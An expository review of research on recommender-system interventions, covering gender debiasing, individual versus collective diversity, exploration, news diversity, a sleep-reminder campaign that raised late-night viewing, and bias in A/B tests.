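An intervention can also try to remove differences between the recommendations that men and women receive. In *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (2025), Krause, Göritz and Gratz tested how people react to this by recommending adult education courses to participants in Germany and analysing 762 responses. In the training data, women chose a course on baking a vegan Black Forest cherry cake 38% of the time when they saw it, and men 9% of the time. A debiased recommender should rank this course lower for women and higher for men.

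Participants rated the ordinary recommendations higher on average, but the difference came from women. Men slightly preferred the debiased recommendations, though not significantly. Half of the participants read a short explanation of gender bias before seeing their recommendations, which had no significant effect on their ratings.

Women made up 74% of the people in the training data. They may have preferred the ordinary recommendations because these already fitted the majority's interests, or because of a difference between men and women unrelated to group size. Krause and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Their participants also took part only once and stated their preferences without having to enrol in a course.

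The study changed how users' own gender affected their recommendations, not the gender of the people recommended, so it doesn't test whether music listeners would accept recommendations with more women artists. It does show that one group can like an intervention less than another group does. If members of that group then leave the service, their departure could start a sampling loop like the one in the voice-assistant example.

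### Effects on other kinds of items

Even if users accept an intervention, it may change their interest in items that it doesn't cover. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Mitigating Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (Yao, 2021) models two groups of users and two related categories of items, such as courses in mathematics and computing. Each group has a fit rate for each category, the share of its members whose interests and abilities suit the items. Recommending an item to someone can change their fit with that item's category and with the other category.

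Under Yao's assumptions, a fairness rule applied in one category reduces the gap between the groups' fit rates in that category. This result comes from the qualification model of Zhang, Tu and colleagues. Yao's own analysis shows that the gap in the other category can shrink or grow.

Suppose a service recommends mathematics to 30% of women and 60% of men, and enforcing demographic parity changes both figures to 45%. For reasons unrelated to mathematics, women's interest in computing is 10 percentage points lower than men's. The table shows the share of each group interested in computing.

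| Effect of a mathematics recommendation on interest in computing | Women, before | Men, before | Gap, before | Women, with parity | Men, with parity | Gap, with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 20 points | 16% | 32% | 16 points | 19% | 29% | 10 points |
| Lowers it by 20 points | 24% | 28% | 4 points | 21% | 31% | 10 points |

In the second case, a service that checked only its mathematics recommendations would see an improvement while the gap in computing more than doubled. Yao tested the theory only on synthetic data, so it isn't known how often recommendations have such side effects. Re-ranking in music could in principle have similar effects if listeners who discover women artists in one genre spend less time on another genre in which women are already scarce.

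## Measures to broaden what people consume

Re-ranking can shift attention from popular to less popular items without making any one person's choices more varied. Services trying to broaden what people consume can also recommend what similar customers bought, mix random items into a list, or show items they have little data on. Each measure can affect individual and collective diversity differently, and whether it raises or lowers them can depend on what users would have seen otherwise.

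### How the two kinds of diversity move apart

Suppose a bookshop has three customers who buy four books each. Without recommendations, each customer buys only one kind of book. The shop then starts recommending what other customers bought.

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 4 crime | 3 crime, 1 cookery |
| Customer 2 | 4 cookery | 2 cookery, 2 crime |
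| Customer 3 | 4 history | 2 history, 2 crime |
| All sales | 4 crime, 4 cookery, 4 history | 7 crime, 3 cookery, 2 history |
| Gini index of all sales | 0 | 0.28 |

Every customer now buys two kinds of book instead of one, so individual diversity has risen. But two of the three customers added crime novels, whose share of sales rose from 33% to 58%, so collective diversity has fallen.

The reverse could also happen if the shop switched from showing everyone its bestsellers to making personal recommendations. Its customers might move from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, with each reading more narrowly while the shop's sales spread more evenly across titles. Field experiments have found both patterns.

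### An online shop that added recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomised experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1.1 million visitors. Most visitors saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item, and another tenth saw products also bought by people who had bought that item. The retailer retrained both recommenders every three days.

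Both kinds of recommendation made total views and purchases less evenly spread across product types, and "also bought" recommendations had the stronger effect. The table compares each kind with no recommendations. Two product types count as linked if at least one customer bought from both.

| | No recommendations | "Also bought" recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling product type's share of purchases | 2.2% | 5.6% |
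| Five best-selling types' share of purchases | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Average number of types linked to each of the top five | 36 | 52 |
| Items per buyer | 2.44 | 2.56 |

Customers combined more types of product, but they tended to add the same types as each other, as in the bookshop. The pattern was clearest for films, where people who saw "also bought" recommendations chose from a wider range of genres, yet the top genre's share of purchases was 11 percentage points larger than without recommendations. Across the whole shop, most changes in individual diversity were too small to distinguish from chance. Most buyers bought only one item during the experiment, which left little individual variety to measure.

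Niche products lost market share but sold more units than they would have without recommendations, because total sales rose. A maker of such products could therefore gain from a recommender that reduces collective diversity. Lee and Hosanagar had no purchase data beyond the two weeks, so they could not see whether the concentration lasted or kept growing. The results also don't show whether customers' tastes changed or only the products they came across.

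### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the opposite pattern on Spotify. Their experiment covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never listened to a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, each user's home screen offered ten podcasts. One group saw podcasts a model chose for each user, based mainly on their music listening. The other saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country.

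Personalised lists increased the number of people who listened to a podcast by 36% and the number of plays per user by 29%. To measure individual diversity, Holtz and colleagues used the Shannon entropy of each person's listening:

h = −Σ s_c ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of plays that belongs to category c, such as comedy or news. Entropy is 0 for someone who plays only one category and 0.69 for someone who splits their plays equally between two. Among people who would have listened to podcasts whichever list they were shown, personalisation reduced entropy by about 11%.

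The result depends on which users the average includes. Across all users, entropy rose by 21%, because people who play nothing have an entropy of 0 and personalisation led more people to start listening. A service could truthfully report this as an increase in average diversity, even though people who would have listened anyway heard a narrower range.

Collective diversity was higher with personalised lists. Listeners who received them differed more from one another, by about 6% on the study's measure, and the podcasts they chose to follow were less concentrated. The Gini index across the top 200 podcasts was 0.45 for this group, compared with 0.59 for the group that saw popular podcasts.

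Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the retailer's because of the algorithm, the setting or the measure of diversity. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because they found a rise in collective diversity on Spotify even with the Gini index, which Lee and Hosanagar also used. Another likely reason is that the retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts, as in the reversed bookshop example. Personal recommendations can concentrate demand more than no recommendations do, but less than a bestseller list does.

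During the experiment, personalisation also affected listening that began elsewhere in the app, where both groups saw the same content. Plays there rose by about 10%, and entropy among listeners was about 3% lower. These effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared, so the recommendations seem to have changed what people listened to only while the app displayed them, without changing people's tastes.

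The experiment was a weak test of lasting influence, though. Spotify removed the list as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, so many people saw it only briefly. Spotify also never updated the recommendations during the experiment, so their effect could not build up through retraining.

Holtz and colleagues report longer-term data on music listening from an observational study by Anderson and colleagues. Spotify users in that study chose more varied music for themselves than algorithms recommended to them. Users who broadened their listening over time did so by relying less on recommendations. Those with varied tastes were also less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. However, people who want variety may be more inclined to search for music themselves, so the data don't show that recommendations narrowed anyone's taste.

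### Two years of simulated retraining

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) studied a longer feedback loop in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* by simulating 24 months of shopping and music listening. They tested eight recommendation algorithms and retrained each algorithm at the end of every simulated month. The simulations started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users.

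The simulation has an adoption rate η, the chance that a user follows a recommendation when choosing an item. At η = 0 users always choose for themselves, and at η = 1 they always pick from a list of 20 recommended items. The researchers also ran the simulation with rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. On each simulated day, users chose as many items as they had in the real data.

The measure of individual diversity was the Gini index of each person's choices, counting only items the person had chosen at least once. A higher index means less diversity, so the table shows a rise in the index as a fall in diversity.

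| | Higher adoption rates, compared after 24 months | Change over the 24 months at a fixed adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity, Amazon | Small differences, mostly upwards | Falls steadily |
| Individual diversity, Last.fm | Much higher | Falls quickly, then more slowly |
| Collective diversity, Amazon | Generally lower | Falls quickly, then more slowly |
| Collective diversity, Last.fm | Small differences | Falls quickly, then more slowly |

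The choice of algorithm mattered most for collective diversity on Amazon. With SpectralCF, which looks for patterns in the whole network of customers and products, the collective Gini index rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Coffee, the most popular product, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower. SpectralCF and two other algorithms also more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases. A shop that introduced SpectralCF to spread its sales more widely would concentrate them further instead.

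ItemKNN, a simpler algorithm that recommends items similar to a user's earlier choices, directed more attention to niche items. On Last.fm, it produced the largest gains in both individual and collective diversity at full adoption.

People can spread their plays more evenly without discovering anything new. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, artists had almost the same numbers of listeners at the end as at the start. People had mainly spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew. The Gini index doesn't measure this difference, because it is 0 both for someone who plays two artists once each and for someone who plays 50 artists once each.

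### Why diversity also falls without a recommender

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy. The 2026 study revised this and called the apparent increase "illusory", because individual diversity falls over time at every adoption rate. But that includes an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows a recommendation. The recommender can't cause the fall in that case, and the simulation's model of unaided choice is a more likely cause.

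In that model, people choose from a set of items, of which 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are their own past favourites, and 20% are new to them. The chance of choosing item i is proportional to exp(Vᵢ/τ), where

Vᵢ = c + G ln(1 + sᵢ) + λ/(1 + sᵢ) + noise

Here sᵢ is the item's total number of past purchases or plays, λ sets a bonus for rare items, and τ controls how randomly the person chooses. The term c is the same for all items, so it does not affect the choice. G is the Gini index of the person's own past choices and determines how strongly the person is drawn to popular items.

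Suppose customers have bought one product 999 times and another 99 times. If τ = 1 and we ignore the rarity bonus and the noise, a person is 10^G times as likely to choose the popular product as the other one. That is about twice as likely for someone with G = 0.3 and about four times for someone with G = 0.6. People whose past choices are uneven therefore favour popular items more strongly, which can make their choices more uneven still. This feedback loop comes from the assumed behaviour of users and can arise without a recommender.

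The measure may account for part of the fall. Suppose a listener's taste never changes, and 80% of their plays go to one artist and 20% to another. After two plays, the Gini index is 0, because the listener has played either one artist twice or two artists once each. After 100 plays split 80 to 20, it is 0.3. If researchers calculate the index from a person's whole history, as the definition in Barlacchi and colleagues implies, it can rise just because the history gets longer.

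Calling the benefit illusory also confuses two baselines, diversity at the start and diversity without the recommender. On Last.fm, individual diversity had fallen after 24 months with both full and zero adoption of the recommender, but it was higher with full adoption. This is a partial effect, like the one on service B in the first section.

The size of that effect is uncertain because the baseline uses the same model of unaided choice. In that model, people tend to return to popular items and past favourites, so almost any recommender that sometimes suggests something else could look like an improvement. Real people who ignore recommendations may explore more than the simulated ones.

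### Replacing part of a list with random items

The simplest deliberate measure is to replace some recommendations with items picked at random. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, where a filter bubble means that a recommender keeps showing someone a narrow range of content. A large language model played each of 200 simulated film viewers, following written instructions about the viewer's tastes and habits.

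The researchers ran each simulation twice for eight rounds of retraining. In one run, the viewers tried to broaden their horizons and sometimes watched films outside their tastes. In the other, the same viewers relied on the recommender. The measure of how easily people can escape a bubble is

escape potential = categories shown to exploring viewers / categories shown to passive viewers

averaged over the rounds. A higher value means that an effort to explore makes more difference to what the recommender shows.

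Feng and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of two algorithms' recommendations with random items. Escape potential fell slightly at first and was lowest when about 30% of the list was random. It returned to its original level at about 70% and exceeded it only at higher percentages.

Accuracy would fall considerably. TiCoSeRec, the more accurate of the two algorithms, placed a film that the real viewer had gone on to watch among its top 20 recommendations in 25.7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a fully random list. If the service fills randomly chosen places on the list with random items, the hit rate should fall roughly in proportion to the share of places replaced. It would drop to about 18% with 30% random items and about 8% with 70%, before any effect of retraining.

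The decline at 30% may not mean that viewers saw a narrower range, because the ratio can fall even when both groups see more categories. Suppose exploring viewers see 10 categories and passive viewers see 8, which gives a ratio of 1.25. If random films add two categories for everyone, the ratio falls to 12/10 = 1.20.

The fully random recommender's score is another reason for caution. This recommender ignores what viewers do, so it should offer both groups equally varied lists and have a ratio of 1, but its ratio was 1.35. The exploring viewers were also told to be more active, so they may have looked through more recommendations and seen more categories for that reason alone.

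The written instructions fixed the viewers' tastes, so random items could change only what the viewers saw. The researchers also kept the share of random items constant in each run and did not test whether any benefit would remain after a service removed them.

### Planned exploration

An operator can also show items to learn how people respond to them. This planned exploration usually makes results somewhat worse at first, and the benefit comes later.

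Suppose viewers click on a service's established videos 10% of the time. The service gives 1,000 views to each of 20 new videos. Viewers click on one of them 15% of the time and on the others 5% of the time. The new videos receive 1,100 clicks, whereas established videos would have received 2,000 from the same number of views. Once the service has found the best new video, each view it moves there from an established video gains 0.05 clicks on average, so it recovers the 900 lost clicks after moving 18,000 views.

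A test that ended before the gains from exploration outweighed its losses would make exploration look like a failure. A longer test could also miss the benefit if the versions with and without exploration shared their training data, because the version without it would still learn about any good video the other found. And if people soon tired of the video, the gain would fade before it made up for the earlier losses. None of this requires a change in taste, since viewers may have liked this kind of video all along.

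Some exploration targets new users, about whom a service knows little. In *SimTok*, Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a short-video service with more than 4,000 real video descriptions and 20 users played by a language model. Each user named three interests at the start. The researchers varied the share of first recommendations that matched these interests, then repeatedly collected the users' reactions and retrained the recommender.

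When none or only a quarter of the first videos matched users' stated interests, instead of the default 50%, later viewing was more varied and satisfaction stayed high. Sukiennik and colleagues suggest that early surprises let users discover interests they hadn't named. In one case, a user who had asked for history watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped another history video because it wasn't about them. The user's interests changed as well as their exposure, and the case shows that discovering something new can make someone's interests more specific. However, a language model simulated this user, so people may not behave the same way.

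The relation between early matching and later diversity was inconsistent. Viewing was most varied at the end when all the first videos matched the users' interests, but this also reduced satisfaction. With only 20 simulated users, these differences could easily be due to chance.

How a service interprets responses may also matter. By default, the simulated recommender weighted likes, comments and saves equally, counted dislikes against a video and ignored skips. When the researchers weighted comments and saves more heavily than likes and counted skips as negative, viewing became more varied and satisfaction remained high. This measure gives the next model clearer information about which existing videos people valued, but it doesn't add unfamiliar ones.

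### Readers who get unfamiliar news

News services have a particular reason to broaden what people read, since citizens may need to hear about matters outside their own interests. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalised news reduced the variety of what individuals read. Variety also fell in parts of the website that were not personalised, which suggests that recommendations can influence what people seek out on their own.

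Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, in *More of the Same?*, tested the opposite approach by giving people unfamiliar news. Participants first browsed a general news feed and saved at least five articles. Two days later they returned to a new feed. For one group, 70% of the articles resembled those they had saved, and for the other, 30% did. Of the 200 people recruited, 166 completed both sessions.

| | Mostly similar articles | Mostly unfamiliar articles |
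|---|---|---|
| Articles clicked, first session | 5.85 | 5.75 |
| Articles clicked, second session | 5.51 | 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with chosen articles, second session (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.34 |
| Perceived diversity of the feed, second session (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.82 |

Clicks fell more in the group with unfamiliar articles. The difference between the declines had a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, although Kasangu and colleagues describe it as not significant. This result is weak evidence that unfamiliar news reduced engagement. The readers were no less satisfied with what they chose, and they did not perceive the feed as more diverse.

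A recommender trained on these clicks might respond to the lower number by showing less unfamiliar news, even though satisfaction had not fallen. The experiment included no such retraining, and each person saw the new feed only once, so it can't establish whether readers would get used to unfamiliar topics or give up on the service.

Participants' interest in 12 news topics did not change significantly between the two sessions. But they answered the second set of questions about their interests before they saw the unfamiliar feed, so the comparison could not measure whether exposure to it changed their interests.

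## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

The news experiment ended before a recommender could learn from what people read. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed more of the feedback loop in a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which ran a week-long campaign urging people to go to sleep. Users in the campaign group spent more time on the app late at night than the control group, and still did so eight weeks after the campaign. The campaign was meant to improve well-being, not to make recommendations fairer, more robust or more diverse, but it is relevant here because the researchers tried to trace this reversal through the learning of a recommender in everyday use.

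Late-night use matters because it can replace sleep. The Foster School of Business reports research by Uttara Ananthakrishnan in which people who took up TikTok spent more time on screens and slept less, while heavy Netflix use had no measurable effect on sleep.

### One boosted video

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. It plays one full-screen video at a time, and users swipe to get the next. On a typical day, a user is shown about 400 videos, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

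For the campaign, 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, recorded videos shorter than 30 seconds. They told viewers, as a friend would, it was late and time to sleep. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group. Luo, Yao and Zhang analysed 100,000 people from each group, all of whom had used the app on the first day.

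During the campaign, the recommender added a bonus b to the scores of the reminder videos:

score = usual score + b

The bonus applied only to treated users between 1 and 5 a.m., and it ended once a user had received one reminder. It made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. 18.5% of treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of control users, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking. The bonus directly changed at most one of the roughly 3,200 videos a user would see in eight days.

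### Nine weeks of late-night use

During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than control users. Their total use was 2.18% higher, which is about 2.4 minutes a day if the average of 1.8 hours applies to them.

The table shows the difference between the groups in each week. Both groups had the same ranking rule again from week 1.

| Week | Night use, treated compared with control | Total use, treated compared with control |
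|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign) | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 3 | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 5 | +4.4% | +0.9% |
| 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 7 | +4.2% | Not significant |
| 8 | +3.6% | Not significant |

The night effect halved as soon as the campaign ended and then faded slowly. The week 0 figure differs slightly from 14.75% because it comes from a separate analysis with one observation per person per week. That analysis is more trustworthy than the daily one, which exaggerates its precision by treating eight days of the same person's use as independent evidence. Even in the weekly analysis, the night effect in week 8 was almost four standard errors above zero.

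The choice of baseline matters here too. Night use among treated users fell by 20% between the campaign week and week 8, so a platform that followed only these users might have credited the reminders with the drop. But night use also fell by 12% in the control group, perhaps because the campaign coincided with the Labour Day holiday, when people can stay up later. Treated users still ended with more night use than the control group, so the reminders' effect had reversed.

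Night use was already higher in the campaign week, so the results show no early benefit that later disappeared. The reminders may have helped a few people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but this difference was only marginally significant.

### The effect on people who received a reminder

The 14.75% is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to the campaign, whether or not a person received a reminder. More than four-fifths of users assigned to the campaign never received one, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. Researchers can't measure that effect by comparing people who received a reminder with people who didn't, because those who use the app more at night have more chances to get one.

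They can instead divide one difference between the randomised groups by another. Assignment to the campaign raised night use by 0.0574 standard deviations and raised the share of people who received a reminder by 0.1622. If assignment affected night use only through the reminder, that 16.22% of users must account for the whole increase:

0.0574 / 0.1622 = 0.354 standard deviations

This is the effect on compliers, the users who received a reminder because of the bonus and would not have received one otherwise.

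Luo, Yao and Zhang report the effect as a 93% increase, because they estimate average night use without a reminder at 0.381 standard deviations. But that average includes the 34% of users who never opened the app at night during the campaign and so couldn't be compliers. Among the other users, the average is about 0.58, which makes the increase 61%. The true percentage may be lower still, since heavy night users were probably the most likely to receive the boosted video. Even so, the effect is very large for one short video, which is a reason to examine the explanation closely.

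### Forced exploration

Luo, Yao and Zhang propose that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. If a system underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them a celebrity video, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. The campaign could have broken this pattern in four steps:

1. The bonus puts a celebrity's reminder in the feed of a user who would rarely have seen that kind of video.
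2. The user watches it. The system logs this as interest in the video and has no record of whether the user then went to bed.
3. The system updates the user's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises their tastes based on past viewing.
4. Later feeds contain more videos that suit the user, who stays longer and supplies more data of the same kind.

They call this forced exploration. It resembles planned exploration, except that the unfamiliar videos were publicly meant to persuade people to sleep. The platform also wanted to learn how a change in ranking would affect users and the recommender. The recommender's scores combine predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, weighted by business goals. As such a recommender learns more about its users, it will tend to keep them watching, which works against any campaign to reduce use.

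### When a system updates

A mathematical model describes when a temporary boost can have a lasting influence. Let θ be the share of celebrity-related content that would suit a group of users best, and m₀ the system's current estimate of θ, which is also the share it shows them. If the share in the feed is λ, the match between feed and users is

A = 1 − (θ − λ)²

and viewing increases with A. New data move the system's estimate, on average, to

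m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ, with ω = τ / (τ₀ + τ)

where τ₀ is the strength of the evidence behind the old estimate and τ is the strength of the new evidence.

Changing the recommendations has a cost K, which stands for retraining, engineering work and other obstacles. The system therefore makes a change only if the expected gain exceeds K. If viewing is proportional to the match, the expected gain is (m − m₀)², so the system updates only when

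ω|θ − m₀| > √K

Below this threshold, the system keeps its old recommendations despite some evidence against them. Luo, Yao and Zhang call this range the inaction zone.

In the invented example below, the best celebrity share is 40%, the current share is 10%, τ₀ is 9 and K is 0.01. The estimate has to move by more than 10 percentage points to trigger an update.

| | Ordinary data | Data from a boost |
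|---|---|---|
| Strength of new evidence, τ | 1 | 9 |
| Weight on new evidence, ω | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New estimate | 13% | 25% |
| System updates | No | Yes |
| Celebrity share afterwards | 10% | 25% |
| Match between feed and users | 0.91 | 0.98 |

After the boost, total viewing rises by 7%, while viewing of non-celebrity content falls by about 10%. The gain remains after the boost ends because the system has changed its estimate.

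The model shows that the proposed mechanism is possible, but it fits the experiment loosely. It assumes that the system pools responses across a group of users. Treated and control users in the experiment came from the same groups, so an update for a whole group would have reached both and created no difference between them. Most of the measured difference must therefore come from what the system learned about individuals, each of whom received at most one boosted video. The model also has only one period after the campaign, so it can't explain why the effect faded.

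### Changes in the feed

If the recommender had changed its estimates of people's tastes, the change should appear in their feeds. Luo, Yao and Zhang compared the shares of 38 content categories in the two groups' recommendations. These are some of the results:

| Category | Share of recommendations, control group | Relative change in treatment group, campaign week | Relative change in treatment group, weeks 1–8 |
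|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | −1.1% | −0.9% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

The gains were largest in categories that, before the campaign, had often appeared alongside celebrity content in the feeds of people who liked it. The relationship was statistically significant, and the changes outlasted the boost. If the reminder had merely entertained people for one night, it would not obviously have led to fewer book recommendations two months later.

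However, the changes are small. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% to 2.06% of recommendations in the campaign week. Dividing again by 0.1622 gives an increase of about 9% for compliers, which is less than one extra celebrity video in a daily feed of 400. Seven other categories gained more than celebrity entertainment in weeks 1–8, which would be surprising if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities.

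The time of day could also explain some of the pattern, since the recommender uses it to score videos. If late-night feeds usually contain more games and anime and less news, anyone who starts staying up later will get a different mix even if the system's estimate of their tastes stays the same. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

For the second piece of evidence, Luo, Yao and Zhang divided users into fifths by how much celebrity content the system had recommended to them before the campaign. They expected the largest effect in the middle, where the system had some evidence of interest but might still be uncertain.

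| Earlier exposure to celebrity content | Celebrity share of recommendations, control group | Relative change in treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 5.9% | −0.05% |
| Second | 2.4% | +1.13% |
| Third | 1.6% | +1.71% |
| Fourth | 1.1% | +0.62% |
| Lowest fifth | 0.7% | +0.62% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the effects in the second to fifth groups did not differ significantly from the effect in the highest fifth. The prediction is also flexible, because people with little earlier exposure might have no interest in celebrities, or the system might have underestimated their interest most severely. In the second case they should have shown the largest effect, and the data are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

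The researchers saw the system's recommendations but not its internal estimates, and the platform didn't tell them the size of the bonus. Forced exploration is therefore an inference from the feeds.

### Were the reminders advertisements?

A video of a popular actor may work as an advertisement for celebrity content even if the actor is telling people to go to bed. Advertisements can affect people for weeks and can remind them of related things the advertisement doesn't mention. If this video had such an effect, the campaign would have changed what people wanted, and the recommender would only have responded to that change.

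To test this, Luo, Yao and Zhang split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

If the reminder worked as an advertisement, it should have raised the conversion rate (the share of recommended videos that people play) most for content related to celebrities. The rate rose in most categories, including by about 1% for celebrity entertainment, but the increases were not significantly related to how closely a category was linked to celebrities. Luo, Yao and Zhang conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category.

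This is evidence against a simple advertising effect but doesn't rule one out. Suppose a user plays 27 of every 100 celebrity videos in their feed. After seeing the reminder, they would play 30 of the same 100. The recommender responds by adding 20 celebrity videos that suit the user less well, and the user plays 3 of these. The conversion rate is now 33 out of 120, or 27.5%, which is close to the original 27% even though the user's interest has grown.

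The reminders might also have made people like the platform as a whole more. Luo, Yao and Zhang tested this by comparing how much the groups watched live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, and found no difference at any point. They also think one short video is too little to produce an advertising effect this large and long-lasting. But the same objection applies to their own explanation, which requires the recommender to learn a great deal from a single view.

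Another possibility is that the reminder kept some people watching longer on a few nights, and they got used to going to bed later. Luo, Yao and Zhang reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of categories. That reply is weaker if late-night feeds have a different mix anyway.

Both explanations can apply at once. A recommender receives the same data whether it discovers an existing interest or responds to a new one, and in either case it can then strengthen the interest by serving related content. The randomised comparison shows that the campaign increased night use on this platform in 2022. It provides less evidence about how much of the increase came from the recommender's learning, and it did not measure sleep.

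The estimates may be too low, because data from treated users also helped train the control group's recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang expect this bias to be small, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and each user's own history largely determines their feed.

### Changing a recommender without the user noticing

An experiment on YouTube separated the effect of changing what the recommender learns from the effect of persuading the user. For *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in the United States to install a browser extension for four weeks, and analysed data from 1,188 of them. In weeks 2 and 3, the extension played news videos for one group every ten minutes in a background tab they couldn't see. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of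 following the news, and a third group saw no change.

In the group with hidden videos, news rose from 7.9% of recommendations in week 1 to 16.4% during the treatment and 19.0% in week 4, after the extension had stopped playing the videos. News also made up 8.7% of what these people watched in week 4, about twice its week 1 share. The banner had no significant effect on what people watched.

People never saw the hidden videos, so the change must have begun with the recommender and then continued through what people chose to watch. This is good evidence that a temporary change in viewing data can still influence a large commercial recommender after the change has ended. The intervention also didn't reduce people's use of YouTube.

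However, the exposure was far larger than in the sleep campaign, with a new video every ten minutes for two weeks. A preliminary test by Yu and colleagues gives a better indication of a single video's effect. Automated browsers replayed real people's viewing histories and then played between 0 and 20 news videos. After one news video, the share of news in the recommendations was 1.27 times its earlier level, compared with 0.97 times after none. One video can therefore affect recommendations at first, but half of these histories contained 51 videos or fewer. Users of the Chinese platform watch more than twice that many in a day, so one reminder would soon be a tiny part of their history.

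Other research on YouTube suggests how quickly such an influence might fade. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), automated accounts switched from far-right to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos but stayed on the homepage for longer, especially if the account had a long far-right history. A single reminder leaves no such history, so its influence would last eight weeks only if users kept renewing it by watching the videos that followed.

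An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, interrupted the recommender's influence more directly. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes paying some participants to switch off personalised recommendations for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin less than a control group did, while the second showed no significant change in use. But the first group also developed a more negative attitude towards Douyin, so the recommender may not have been the only reason they used it less.

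### Reminders outside the feed

A pop-up message or time limit doesn't add a celebrity video to a user's history, so it can't start the loop that Luo, Yao and Zhang describe. It may also do little to reduce use. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok tested a time-limit tool and found that teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. An executive said internally that the company's videos telling people to take a break were "not altogether effective". These details come from a lawsuit by Kentucky. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the state also alleges that another executive approved the tool only on condition that it had a minimal effect on the company's main measures of success.

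Different people may also need different reminders. In *Can't Stop* (2026), Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues tested three kinds with 104 users of short-video apps over seven days. One was a single pop-up suggesting a break, and the other two gradually made scrolling less comfortable. Highly impulsive people rated the pop-up most effective, while the type of reminder made little difference to people with low impulsivity. A week is too short to show whether users would learn to ignore the pop-up.

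A message to users can also change an algorithm in a helpful direction. For *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (2023), Matias worked with the moderators of a Reddit news forum that had more than 14 million subscribers. A message under some articles from unreliable sources encouraged readers to check the facts and post links to further evidence. Matias and the moderators feared that the algorithm would treat the extra comments as a sign of popularity and rank the articles higher.

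Readers did post more links, but the articles dropped by as many as 25 places on average, enough to take them off most readers' first page. This result came from a later, exploratory analysis that allowed for articles competing in the same ranking, after the planned analysis was inconclusive. The articles also received lower vote scores, which Reddit's published code uses to rank them. The moderators had predicted that the articles would move in the opposite direction, even though they knew the forum well and had some of the code.

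## Testing for long-run effects and designing for them

The reversal in the sleep-reminder experiment (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026) was visible because the platform kept a large control group and followed it for eight weeks after the campaign. Most companies rely on shorter A/B tests, which randomly give a small share of users a new version and compare them with users of the old one. Even a long A/B test can mislead if both versions learn from data that mostly reflect the old system.

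### Why a small test can miss the effect of a full launch

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, gave a formula for this error. Let D₀ be the conditions that develop when everyone uses the old version, including people's habits, the available content and the training data. D₁ is the same for the new version, and Dᵨ describes conditions during a test in which a share ρ of users has the new version. If Y is the average outcome for a version's users, such as time spent watching, then

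effect of full launch = Y_new(D₁) − Y_old(D₀)

measured effect = Y_new(Dᵨ) − Y_old(Dᵨ)

The bias is the measured effect minus the effect of full launch, which rearranges to

bias = [Y_new(Dᵨ) − Y_new(D₁)] − [Y_old(Dᵨ) − Y_old(D₀)]

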